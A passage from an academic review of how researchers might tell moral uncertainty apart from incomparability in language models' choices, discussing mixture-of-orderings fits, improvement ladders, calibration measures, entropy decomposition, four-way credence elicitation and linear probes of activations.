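where πₖ is the weight of ordering k and Pₖ is its Bradley–Terry win rate. The term αₖ is the chance that the model ignores the scores and picks at random. For example, if an ordering favours A with a probability of 0.95 and α is 0.2, A wins with a probability of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86. The researchers included this term because models sometimes resist choosing in difficult ethical cases and say they are picking at random.

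α has the same value for every pair within an ordering, so it can't represent incomparability, which should affect only some pairs. If a model chose at random only on its hardest pairs, the formula would tend to give the items in those pairs similar scores, as it would if the model ranked them as almost equally good.

The researchers summarised each result as an effective number of orderings, which is the exponential of the entropy of the orderings' weights. This number is 1 if one ordering has all the weight, 2 if two orderings have equal weight, and about 1.4 if one has 90% and another has 10%.

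| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 2.99 |

(The fitting procedure converged poorly for Qwen 2.5 on the Moral Machine and for Qwen 3.6 on half-lives, so those two figures are less reliable.)

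On the Moral Machine cases, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.00 to 4.89 across models, compared with 2.57 for human choices. The largest human ordering, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4's single ordering resembled the largest human one. DeepSeek's 4.89 is close to the maximum of 5 that the researchers allowed, and their method was less accurate in simulations with five true orderings. DeepSeek's figure may therefore mean only that a handful of orderings didn't describe its choices well.

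The researchers also tested the mixture's predictions by hiding every comparison of a fifth of the pairs and fitting the formula to the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden results at least as well as a single ordering did, and its advantage was largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives. But it can't explain all the violations. Gemma 4 violated strong stochastic transitivity on the Moral Machine cases under every combination of prompt and order, although the mixture fitted to its choices had only one ordering.

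### Several orderings where there is one right answer

The results for half-lives are the main reason not to identify these orderings with the permissible orderings that, according to Hájek and Rabinowicz, make options incomparable. An isotope has one half-life, so only one ranking is correct and reasonable people have nothing to weigh differently. Yet four of the seven models had several effective orderings, up to 4.48 for Qwen 2.5.

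The city populations show how this can happen. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. DeepSeek's dominant ordering placed it 41st of the 50 cities, but two others, with weights of 29% and 12%, placed it third, almost level with New York. DeepSeek made large, persistent mistakes about particular cities, in different directions on different trials, which the researchers call "structured confusion". These conflicting orderings don't mean that Denver and New York are incomparable in population.

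The researchers interpret the orderings as competing values when the task is moral and as confusion when it is factual. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on what they already know about the tasks. The formula and fitting method are the same for both kinds of task, and the number of orderings doesn't distinguish them. The Moral Machine cases gave more orderings than the half-lives task for four models, fewer for two, and the same number for one. Some of the moral orderings could also come from confusion, for instance about how a particular label describes a pedestrian.

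A count of one is also hard to interpret, because a model may have a single ordering whether it knows the answers or knows nothing about them. Gemma 4 had a single ordering for each of the two factual tasks, as a well-informed model should. OLMo also had a single ordering for half-lives, but the researchers suggest that models that know nothing about half-lives may settle on one uninformative ranking.

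A researcher could test whether ignorance causes a model to order half-lives differently each time by putting the correct figures in the prompt. If the orderings then became the same, ignorance was the cause. No one has a list of correct answers for the Moral Machine, and a model that changed its choices after reading a moral argument might just be deferring to it.

The researchers acknowledge that the method also can't distinguish several separate orderings from errors that are correlated across items. We should expect correlated errors if a model draws a weight for each choice from a continuous range, because a weight that favours one young pedestrian favours other young pedestrians too. A single range of weights might then look like two or three separate value systems. The formula also has no term for the prompt or the order of the options, so an ordering it finds might partly reflect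 one way of asking the question.

### Ladders of improvements

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, come closer to a small-improvement test and cite Hare's work on mild sweetening as their inspiration. They took statements from the experiments by Mazeika and colleagues and turned each into a seven-step ladder, with the original statement as the fourth step. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones by changing a single property, such as the severity of a recession.

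Another model, GPT-5.5, audited the 146 ladders. It compared every pair of steps in both orders, checked whether each step was a genuine improvement, and put each ladder's seven shuffled steps back in order. 100 ladders passed. Ajayi and colleagues then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, running each comparison 20 times, ten in each order. This gave 3,000 curves for each model. Each curve shows how often each of the seven steps of one ladder beat one outside statement.

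Their main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall as the ladder rises. It averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations, ranging from 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, when it reasoned before answering, to 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 that had only its initial training on text. The researchers scored that version by its probabilities rather than its answers, which may have lowered its score because even a tiny dip in probability counts as a fall.

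When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. A step's position on its ladder also helped predict held-out choices. Many of the falls therefore probably reflect a conflict between a model's choices rather than a failure to see which step was better. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

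Incoherence here means a pattern in which the improved A beats A, A beats B, and B beats the improved A. Incomparability can't justify this pattern if "beats" means that the model judges one option better than the other, because if every permissible ordering ranks the improved A above A, and A above B, then every one ranks the improved A above B. Moral uncertainty can't justify it either if the model draws its hypotheses in the same way each time, since improving A can only raise the share of hypotheses that favour it over B.

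However, a forced choice doesn't show that the model made those judgments. A model might regard B as incomparable with both versions of A, pick A over B because the prompt demanded an answer, and later pick B over the improved A for the same reason. Its picks would form a cycle even though the only ranking it endorsed was the improved A over A. Allowing the answer "neither is better" would have let the researchers distinguish this from incoherence.

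Strict monotonicity can also give opposite scores to two models that treat the options alike. Suppose both models find all seven steps of a ladder incomparable with an outside statement. The first chooses at random, with equal odds, on every trial. By chance, its win rate will almost always drop from one step to the next at least once, so only about 0.2% of its curves will pass. The second always chooses whichever option comes first, so every step scores exactly 50% and every curve passes.

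The second model passes because Ajayi and colleagues count a flat curve as monotone. That makes sense for their purpose, since a flat curve contains no reversal, but a model can then score high because it fails to respond to improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had some of the highest scores for strict monotonicity, but its average win rates were notably flat across the seven steps. With reasoning turned on, only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any configuration.

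A flat curve alone isn't evidence of incomparability. If the outside statement is that a terrible disaster has occurred, even the lowest step of most ladders will beat it every time, so the curve will be flat at 100%. Only a flat stretch near 50% would suggest that the model didn't rank the options, and that could have any of the causes already described. The researchers also used temperature 0, at which ten repetitions of a prompt usually give the same answer, so most win rates should be close to 0%, 50% or 100%. Ajayi and colleagues report that they were usually near 0% or 100%. A gradual rise from 55% to 75% could therefore hardly appear.

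The choice of topics makes the test even less relevant. Ajayi and colleagues left out jobs and careers because people disagree about what makes one career better than another. That made sense because their test needs an undisputed order within each ladder, but a choice between careers is the standard example of incomparability. A small-improvement test also needs outside statements that the models rank about level with the original statement, and they did not choose the outside statements that way.

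One result might still suggest a link with hard choices. Strict monotonicity was much lower for religion and personal freedom, where people's values conflict, than for life and species. For models that reasoned first, it averaged 43% for religion, 39% for personal freedom and 89% for life and species. But the researchers had only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so a few awkwardly worded steps could have produced the difference.

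### Can one moral ranking, or several, explain the choices?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested moral choices more directly. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions and asked which situation was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and the US ambassador to Britain jokes about the stupidity of Americans. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, from more to less severe, and presented each pair in both orders. The five models, six sets and two orders produced 60 choice sets, each with one probability for every pair of principles.

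They read these probabilities directly from each model's first token, so sampling error was not a problem. They then checked each choice set against three standards:

- A single ranking predicts the more likely choice in every pair. This held in 36 of the 60 sets.
- A single ranking predicts every choice with a probability of at least 0.9. This held in 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
- The probabilities could come from drawing a ranking at random from some fixed mixture. This held in 13 sets.

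Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choice among seven items fit a single ranking, so 36 out of 60 shows that the models' choices were far more orderly than random ones.

Choices can meet either the one-ranking standard or the mixture standard without meeting the other. Suppose that x beats y every time, y beats z every time, and x beats z half the time. The ranking x, y, z matches at least half the choices for each pair, so a single ranking fits. A mixture doesn't, because every ranking in it would have to place x above y and y above z, and x would then beat z every time. If instead x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x 60% of the time each, a mixture can fit the choices but no single ranking can.

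A model that handles doubt by drawing one hypothesis for each choice, or incomparability by drawing one permissible ordering, should always pass the mixture test. Since 47 of the 60 sets failed, these models were probably not choosing in either way, at least when they had to answer in a single token without reasoning. Doubt and incomparability both remain possible if the models handle them differently.

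The finding seems to conflict with the success of mixtures in *Multiple latent orderings*. This may be partly because Wasson and colleagues used a pass-or-fail test, which a set of choices fails even if it departs only slightly from a mixture. Fitting the best available mixture is less demanding. The models, tasks and methods of recording choices also differed.

Averaging over choice sets may also make a model's choices look more consistent than they are. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its choice sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged probabilities passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 sets passed separately. This can happen if, for example, a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x under one wording, and makes the opposite choices under another. The average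 is then 50% for every pair, which a mixture fits perfectly. The four averaged rankings all put physical care first and loyalty last, so a reader who saw only those averages would think the models shared a stable moral hierarchy.

In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of presentation within each pair changed the ranking of the principles or the way the choices failed to form one. Neither doubt about morality nor a range of permissible weightings gives a reason to expect the order of two sentences to matter.

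Wasson and colleagues argue that if no ranking fits a model's choices, nobody is justified in saying that the model weighs moral values. The argument assumes completeness, as the researchers note when they define a ranking, so it goes too far if some options are incomparable. Someone can weigh loyalty against liberty carefully and conclude that neither violation is worse. If she is forced to choose anyway, her choices may fit no ranking.

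They looked for answers outside the two options. Gemini sometimes gave probability to words such as "Both" and "Neither", but never more than 0.074%, so leaving these words out hardly affected the results. However, the prompt told Gemini to respond with only a number, so the low figure doesn't show that Gemini nearly always thought one situation was worse.

### Completeness in a study of investments

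Buchanan and Foster report a measure of completeness. They gave 12 models choices between investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation that measured its risk. One option might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to name an option in a single token.

Their measure of completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted labels, which isn't completeness in the usual sense. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.495, "B" 0.495 and all other tokens 0.01, its completeness is 0.99. It would score the same if it gave "A" 0.99 and "B" 0. The measure shows how well a model follows the instruction to name an option, and a high score is compatible with any view of how the options compare. A model would lose completeness by answering "neither", but also by beginning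 its reply with "I".

Their other results are more informative about whether one ranking lies behind the choices. The models ranked investments consistently, with perfect or near-perfect transitivity scores, and responded smoothly to gradual changes in risk and return. All were risk-averse, though to different degrees. Their investment choices were much more orderly than their moral choices, perhaps because each investment consisted of two numbers that a model could combine by a fixed formula. Return and risk conflict, so a conflict between two considerations need not make a model's choices unstable.

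The strength of the models' preferences was less stable than their order. Moving an option to another position, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster found that these shifts changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent. A model is likely to be close to indifferent in a hard moral case, so a change in its verdict may have nothing to do with the values at stake.

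## Can calibration separate uncertainty from incomparability?

Uncertainty and incomparability can produce the same win rates, so researchers often can't distinguish them from choices alone. A researcher could instead ask a model how confident it is that one option is better, and check whether it is well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the statements it gives 80% confidence should be true.

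The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and answers 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

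Measuring calibration requires knowing which answers are correct, and there is no agreed answer for Sartre's student. If the two options are incomparable, "staying is better" and "going is better" are both false, so a model that gives each statement 50% is too confident in both. A test that always marks one of the two as correct can't detect this. Calibration also describes a set of answers, so it wouldn't show whether a single score of 50 reflects uncertainty or incomparability.

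### Substitutes for a correct answer

Researchers could count a verdict as correct when experts agree on it. This works well in medicine because patients' outcomes show which doctors to trust. Moral experts have no comparable track record, and they disagree in contested cases.

Calibration can be scored against the majority verdict when people disagree, but this distorts the measure. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) considers a classifier that predicts the human vote perfectly. If 60 of 100 people choose a label, the classifier gives that label 60%. Because the majority's label always counts as correct, the classifier is right every time on such items, and its confidence counts as 40 points too low. The paper tests this on about 1,500 sentence pairs, with 100 people judging how the second sentence in each pair related to the first. The perfect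 predictor had an expected calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier.

A similar problem may affect language models that mark students' work. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), Claude Haiku had an expected calibration error of 0.051 on 1,887 decisions where the human annotators were unanimous, and 0.209 on 213 where they split two to one. The model may be worse at judging its own accuracy on hard cases, or the majority label may be less reliable when annotators disagree.

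Baan and colleagues propose comparing a model's probabilities with the share of human votes for each option instead. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. If people split 50–50 over the student and a model gives each option 0.5, this measure is 0. But the model has only predicted that people disagree. People might also split evenly over which of two cities is larger, and predicting that split perfectly would not show that neither city is larger.

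*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used the spread of human votes as its target. For 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, it compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The best single models, from the GPT family, differed from the human share by 0.25 on average and by about 0.34 where people were most divided. In those cases the models often repeated one verdict. The study excluded the few comments that said no one was at fault, everyone was, or information was missing, so its target could show a division between two verdicts but not a neutral judgment.

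Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared 22 models with 132 people on 20 scenarios from the high-ambiguity set by Scherrer and colleagues. In 60% of the scenarios, between 30% and 70% of people chose the action that broke a moral rule. Newer Claude and GPT models gave that action a probability between 30% and 70% in at most 20% of scenarios. For two small older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, the probability fell in that range about as often as the human share did. Sauter and Schirmer attribute this to noise because the two models matched the human verdict (for the action, against it, or ambiguous) in only 6 and 7 of the 20 scenarios, but they say Claude 3 Haiku, which matched 9, mirrors human hesitation. A difference of two or three scenarios is too small to support that contrast.

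A program that always answered 50% would do well on both tests. One of Sauter and Schirmer's measures is cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident answers that people reject. Lower scores are better, and the program would always score ln 2, or about 0.69 (assuming natural logarithms), while the best of the 22 models scored 0.74. The Reddit dilemmas were spread fairly evenly between complete disagreement and complete consensus, so the program would miss the human share by about 0.25 on average, roughly as much as the best GPT models did. Matching the spread of votes is therefore weak evidence that a model has judged the options.

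### Inferring a true label from split votes

Researchers can also treat the correct answer as unknown and estimate it. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, did this with more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people. The annotators had judged whether tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments expressed moral foundations such as care, fairness or loyalty. The researchers used a Bayesian model that estimates each text's true label and each annotator's error rates together. The probability of label k is proportional to

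πₖ × Πⱼ P(annotator j's answer | label k),

where πₖ is how common the label is and Πⱼ multiplies over the annotators.

Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the top 25% of annotators for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to texts that express a moral foundation and texts that don't. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content, compared with 52.7% for people. They wrongly reported moral content in 16.1% of the texts without it, compared with 10.1% for people.

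These error rates show what the method does with disagreement. Suppose ten annotators with the average human error rates split five to five over whether a text expresses care. The split is

(0.473 × 0.527)⁵ ÷ (0.101 × 0.899)⁵ ≈ 156

times as likely if the text does express care. With even odds beforehand, the probability that it does is over 99%. That is sensible if people often overlook moral content and rarely imagine it.

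Skorski and Landowska's formula treats disagreement only as annotators' errors about a true label, although they describe their approach as capturing inherent human disagreement. If a researcher used it to judge which of two options is better, with only "A" and "B" as labels, it could turn an even vote into near certainty that one option is better when neither is. In their study, the question was whether a text expressed a moral value, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well models compare options.

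### Splitting entropy between runs

Another method needs no correct answers, because it compares a model's runs with one another. A run here is anything that yields its own probability for each option, such as a separately trained copy of the model or a fresh attempt at reasoning through the case. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, give the standard formula:

total entropy = average entropy within runs + mutual information between runs.

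The total uncertainty is the entropy of the runs' average probabilities, and it has two parts. The first is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the run would help someone predict the answer. Researchers usually interpret it as "epistemic" uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce. The second is the average entropy within runs. They usually interpret this as "aleatoric" uncertainty, which more knowledge could not reduce, like the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Scherrer and colleagues used the same arithmetic to compare different wordings of a scenario.

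Suppose every run gives staying a probability of 0.5. The average is also 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each run also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.

Now suppose half the runs assign staying a probability of 0.9 and the other half assign it 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so the total entropy is still 1 bit. But each run has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits are mutual information. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating groups of neural networks, starts from the same contrast between networks that all give middling probabilities and networks that disagree.

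It is tempting to conclude that the model is ignorant when the runs disagree and that it finds the options incomparable when every run gives 0.5. But each pattern has several possible causes:

| What the model is doing | Every run gives 0.5 | Half the runs give 0.9, half give 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| It is unsure which option is better | Every run reports the same divided confidence | Each run adopts one moral theory |
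| It treats the options as incomparable | Every run splits evenly because neither is better | Each run applies one permissible weighting |
| It is not comparing the options | Training has produced a default of 0.5 | Each run favours the option that its prompt lists first |

If the runs give different permissible weights to the mother's need and the country's, the mutual information is high, which looks like ignorance even though there is no right weight to learn. If a model is trained to answer 0.5 by default, there is no mutual information, so the answer looks like irreducible uncertainty, although a different instruction might remove it. A model that is uncertain between moral theories but weighs them the same way in every run also has no mutual information, even if a good argument would change its verdict.

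Irreducible randomness doesn't fit incomparability well. We are uncertain which side a fair coin will land on, but if staying and going are incomparable, no later result would make one of them better.

The split also depends on what the researcher counts as a run. If she records only the option the model chose in each run, every run has a probability of 0 or 1 and so no entropy of its own. The whole bit then becomes mutual information, even if the model's underlying probability was 0.5 every time. If she treats all the runs as a single model, the whole bit becomes irreducible. Alamri and colleagues argue that such measures follow from modelling decisions and are not basic quantities with one correct definition.

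*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose et al., 2026) reports that the aleatoric and epistemic parts of uncertainty are highly correlated in practice, and that the epistemic part shrinks as models grow. It attributes some of this to the number of runs, because a few runs cannot produce every combination of the two parts. Low mutual information from a few runs of a large model is therefore weak evidence that the model has nothing left to learn.

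### Adding noise to moral choices

*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) applied an entropy formula of this form to moral dilemmas. The researchers gave 32 open models 9,000 Moral Machine scenarios, 1,000 for each of nine contrasts such as young against old and more lives against fewer, and read the probabilities of "Case 1" and "Case 2" from each model's next-token distribution. Confidence varied more between models than between contrasts, which suggests that it depended more on how developers had built a model than on the moral question.

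They then used dropout to add random noise while the models were answering, switching off a random 5% or 10% of each model's attention weights. These weights control how much the model draws on each part of the prompt. Total entropy and mutual information rose (p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰), but average entropy within scenarios hardly changed.

On a separate set of 10,000 scenarios, the distance between model and human preferences across the nine contrasts fell for 24 models with 10% dropout, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. Qwen3-1.7B improved the most, from 1.81 to 1.30. The distance also fell from 0.70 to 0.55 for Llama-3.1-70B, but rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for Qwen2.5-14B. Models whose mutual information rose more tended to move closer to human preferences.

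Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to human moral judgment. But they measure mutual information between the scenario and the choice, not between runs on the same scenario. If a model always chooses Case 1 in half the scenarios and always chooses Case 2 in the rest, its total entropy and mutual information are both 1 bit, even though it has no uncertainty about any scenario. A rise in mutual information with no change in average entropy therefore means that the models' choices depended more on the scenario, not that the models became less confident about each one.

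The experiment shows that dropout often brings models' average preferences closer to people's, but not whether the models were unsure which group to save or regarded neither choice as better. Repeating each scenario many times with different random weights switched off would give the mutual information between runs, but any of the causes in the table could still explain it.

### Questions with several correct answers

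Factual questions with more than one correct answer can test these measures. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) use questions such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence between the model's probabilities and the true distribution of answers.

When only one answer is correct, high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't give much of it to the correct answer. This doesn't hold when several answers are correct. A 50–50 prediction is perfect if the true distribution is 50–50, but it is off by 1 bit if one answer is always correct. No calculation from the prediction alone can distinguish these cases. Mutual information can't distinguish them either. If each model in a group is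 certain of a different answer, their mutual information is as high as it can be, yet the average of their predictions is perfect if all those answers are equally correct.

Their experiments agree with the proofs. The experiments measured how often a method correctly ranked two questions by the model's epistemic uncertainty, where guessing would score 0.5. Mutual information between three models scored 0.85 to 0.87 on trivia questions with one answer. It scored 0.50 to 0.51 on one set of questions with several answers and 0.58 to 0.60 on another.

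The analogy with morality is imperfect, because Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution of answers from how often each one appears with the relevant facts in Wikipedia. By their definition, a model that always answers "oxygen" has high epistemic uncertainty, even though its answer is always correct. Similarly, a model that always tells the student to stay need not be ignorant if both options are permissible. Still, if these measures fail on questions whose correct answers researchers can list, we have little reason to trust them on questions where nobody can list the correct answers.

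Other recent work tries to measure ambiguity separately. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that a model's answers to "Who won the championship in 2024?" may vary because the question doesn't name a sport or because the model doesn't know the result. It proposes estimating ambiguity from the possible interpretations of a question instead of from the answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adjusting uncertainty scores for ambiguity helps predict which answers are wrong.

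This could help to identify moral verdicts that are middling only because the prompt doesn't specify in what respect an option should be better. If a score stays at 50 once the prompt specifies this, the cause could still be uncertainty or incomparability. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates ambiguity in the prompt, gaps in knowledge and randomness in sampling, but incomparability is none of these. Even with a clear question, a fully informed model and no randomness in sampling, there might be no better option.

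### Asking for four separate credences

The most promising design is to ask the model to divide 100% of its confidence among four statements: A is better, B is better, they are exactly equal, and neither is better but they are not equal. An unsure model could answer 50, 50, 0 and 0, and a model that treats the options as incomparable could answer 5, 5, 0 and 90.

A researcher can then score the answers on cases where people agree which statement is true. One suitable measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's credence in each statement and that statement's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A lower score means the credences were closer to the truth.

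| Credences in A, B, equal, neither | Score if A is better | Score if neither is better |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| 30%, 30%, 0%, 40% | 0.740 | 0.540 |
| 5%, 5%, 0%, 90% | 1.715 | 0.015 |

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that a model gets its best expected score only by reporting its actual credences. If the model in the middle row does so, its expected score under those credences is 0.66. If it instead gave 100% to "neither", its expected score would worsen to 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

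Calibration should be a separate check. When a model gives 40% to "neither", "neither" should be the agreed relation about 40% of the time. But if each relation were correct in a quarter of the cases, a model could be perfectly calibrated by giving every relation 25% in every case. Its Brier score would then be 0.75 in every case, which would show that it can't tell the cases apart.

### What would count as agreement?

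People readily agree that one option is better when, for instance, it is better in every respect that matters. Saving one stranger and saving another might count as equal options if the strangers differ only in name.

"Neither" needs a stricter standard. If half the judges say that A is better and half say that B is, they haven't agreed on an answer, so the case shouldn't count as "neither". It should count only if nearly all the judges, say 90%, individually choose "neither" when all four answers are available. The judges should know the relevant facts, come from different moral traditions, and give the same answer after a slight improvement to either option.

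Even this standard depends on a disputed theory. Someone who agrees with Regan that one of the three ordinary relations always holds will never choose "neither", and Broome would call many of these cases vague. If the panel includes enough such people, no case will qualify. If the researcher excludes them, the researcher has assumed that incomparability exists before testing whether the model identifies it.

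A researcher can avoid the dispute by stipulating the answer. The prompt could reuse the earlier scores, 8 and 2 for staying and 3 and 7 for going, with one of two rules for weighing them. Under the first rule, a single weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is correct, but nobody knows which, and all are equally likely. The right credences are then 50% that staying is better, 50% that going is better, and 0% for each of the other two answers. Under the second, every weight in that range is equally reasonable, and an option is better only if it scores higher at all of them, so the right credence in "neither" is 100%.

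If staying's first score rises from 8 to 8.2, the right credences in the version with one correct weight become about 55% for staying and 45% for going. In the version with many reasonable weights, the credence in "neither" should remain at 100%. A model that answers both versions alike can't distinguish doubt from incomparability even when the prompt states the difference. A model that passes has shown only that it can apply the definitions when given the weights, and it might not apply them to the student's story, which gives none.

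### From agreed cases to contested ones

A model that scores well on agreed cases may not score well on contested ones. Agreed cases are likely to be easier, and a model could recognise plain incomparability but be unreliable when informed people disagree about how the options compare. Well-known cases might also be in its training text. Sartre's student is therefore a poor test, since a model may give "neither" a high credence after training on text that says philosophers use the case as an example of incomparability.

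A model could also earn a good score by predicting what the judges will say. Its 90% for "neither" would then be a forecast of their agreement, just as 50% for each option can be a forecast of a split vote. Asking the model separately about the options and the judges would help if the answers sometimes differed. If they never did, the researcher couldn't tell which question the model was answering.

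Training for neutrality could also inflate the model's credence in "neither". A researcher can check for this by including cases on controversial subjects where one option is clearly better. Vagueness is harder to accommodate. If it is indeterminate whether A is better, none of the four statements is clearly true, and the model can't report that with credences that must add up to 100%. A fifth answer, "there is no determinate fact", would help, but judges might agree even less about when it applies.

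Finally, stated credences might not match the model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder found that a single degree of belief predicted many of a capable model's answers to factual questions, and a researcher could test whether the four credences predict its behaviour in the same way. A model that gives "neither" 90% should rarely change its verdict after a small improvement to one option, and should give up little to learn which option is better. If it gives up a lot, its credences are probably a poor guide to how it treats the options.

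## Can probes of a model's internal activations separate them?

A researcher who doesn't trust a model's stated credences could look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Each layer updates a vector of these numbers for every token in the prompt, and the model calculates its next-token probabilities from the last of these vectors. Different vectors can produce the same probabilities for "stay" and "go", so the activations can contain information that the output doesn't show. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small model's sampled responses to a maths question agreed on a wrong answer, although its internal state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

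If a model represents moral uncertainty and incomparability differently, a probe might detect the difference even when the verdicts are identical. No study appears to have trained a probe to detect incomparability. The closest work is on missing knowledge, ambiguity, unanswerable questions and moral conflict.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a question is ambiguous. She collects clear and ambiguous questions, labels them 0 and 1, and runs them through the model. For each question she records the vector h at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt. A linear probe then computes

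p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to the labels, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The weights define a direction: the further h lies along it, the higher the probe's score.

She then has to test the probe on new questions, because a probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels. For instance, in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes with 2,049 parameters on 64 texts each. A common test score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random ambiguous question above a random clear one. Guessing gives 0.5. She can also retrain the probe on arbitrary labels. If it does almost as well, it is probably memorising.

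A probe's high score on new questions shows that the information is present in the activations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, warns that the model may not use it. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) found many such cases in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*. They used a second network to break the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into separate features, then looked for features that were more active when the model was confidently wrong than when it was confidently right. They suppressed 137 of these features one at a time, and for 68% of them, accuracy hardly changed. Suppressing one feature linked to uncertainty lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

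Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by steering along it. They add a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes.

### Missing knowledge and inherent randomness

To tell moral uncertainty from incomparability, a probe would have to separate states that produce the same spread of answers. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, attempted something similar for ordinary text. The words "Vänern is the largest lake in" have essentially one correct continuation, which a model may not know, whereas "Vänern is" has many natural continuations that more knowledge would not reduce to one.

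The researchers took tokens that LLaMA 7B predicted with high uncertainty and gave the same text to a larger LLaMA model. They labelled a token knowable if the larger model's prediction was nearly certain, and unknowable if it was about as uncertain as the small model's. They trained each probe only on tokens where the small model's entropy fell in a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits, so the probe couldn't succeed by measuring that entropy.

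The probe's AUROC on Wikipedia articles was 0.94 when a 30B model supplied the labels, compared with 0.54 for the best cutoff on the small model's entropy. The same probe scored 0.82 on code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer sites. These tests left out tokens where the larger model was only moderately sure. Including them lowered accuracy from the high 80s to about 75% in one pairing of models.

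The design is worth copying, but its labels wouldn't work for the choice Sartre's student faced. A larger model would probably also be split between "stay" and "go", since the people who wrote its training text disagree. The method would then label the choice unknowable whether or not one option is better.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no probe. They showed the model a copy of the prompt with a candidate answer filled in, then repeated the original prompt. They expected the model to copy the answer more readily when it lacked knowledge. The test gave an AUROC of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B but failed on the Pythia models. In a moral case, an unsure model might likewise adopt a suggested verdict more readily, though a model trained to be agreeable might do so whether it was unsure or judged the options incomparable.

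Later studies have probed for ambiguity. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite clear medical questions as vague ones and trained a probe to tell the versions apart before the model answered. When the probe's score was high, their system asked the user for clarification, which helped raise accuracy by an average of 9.48% over the baselines. The two versions share a medical topic, but the vague one often contains fewer clinical details, so the probe may partly detect missing detail.

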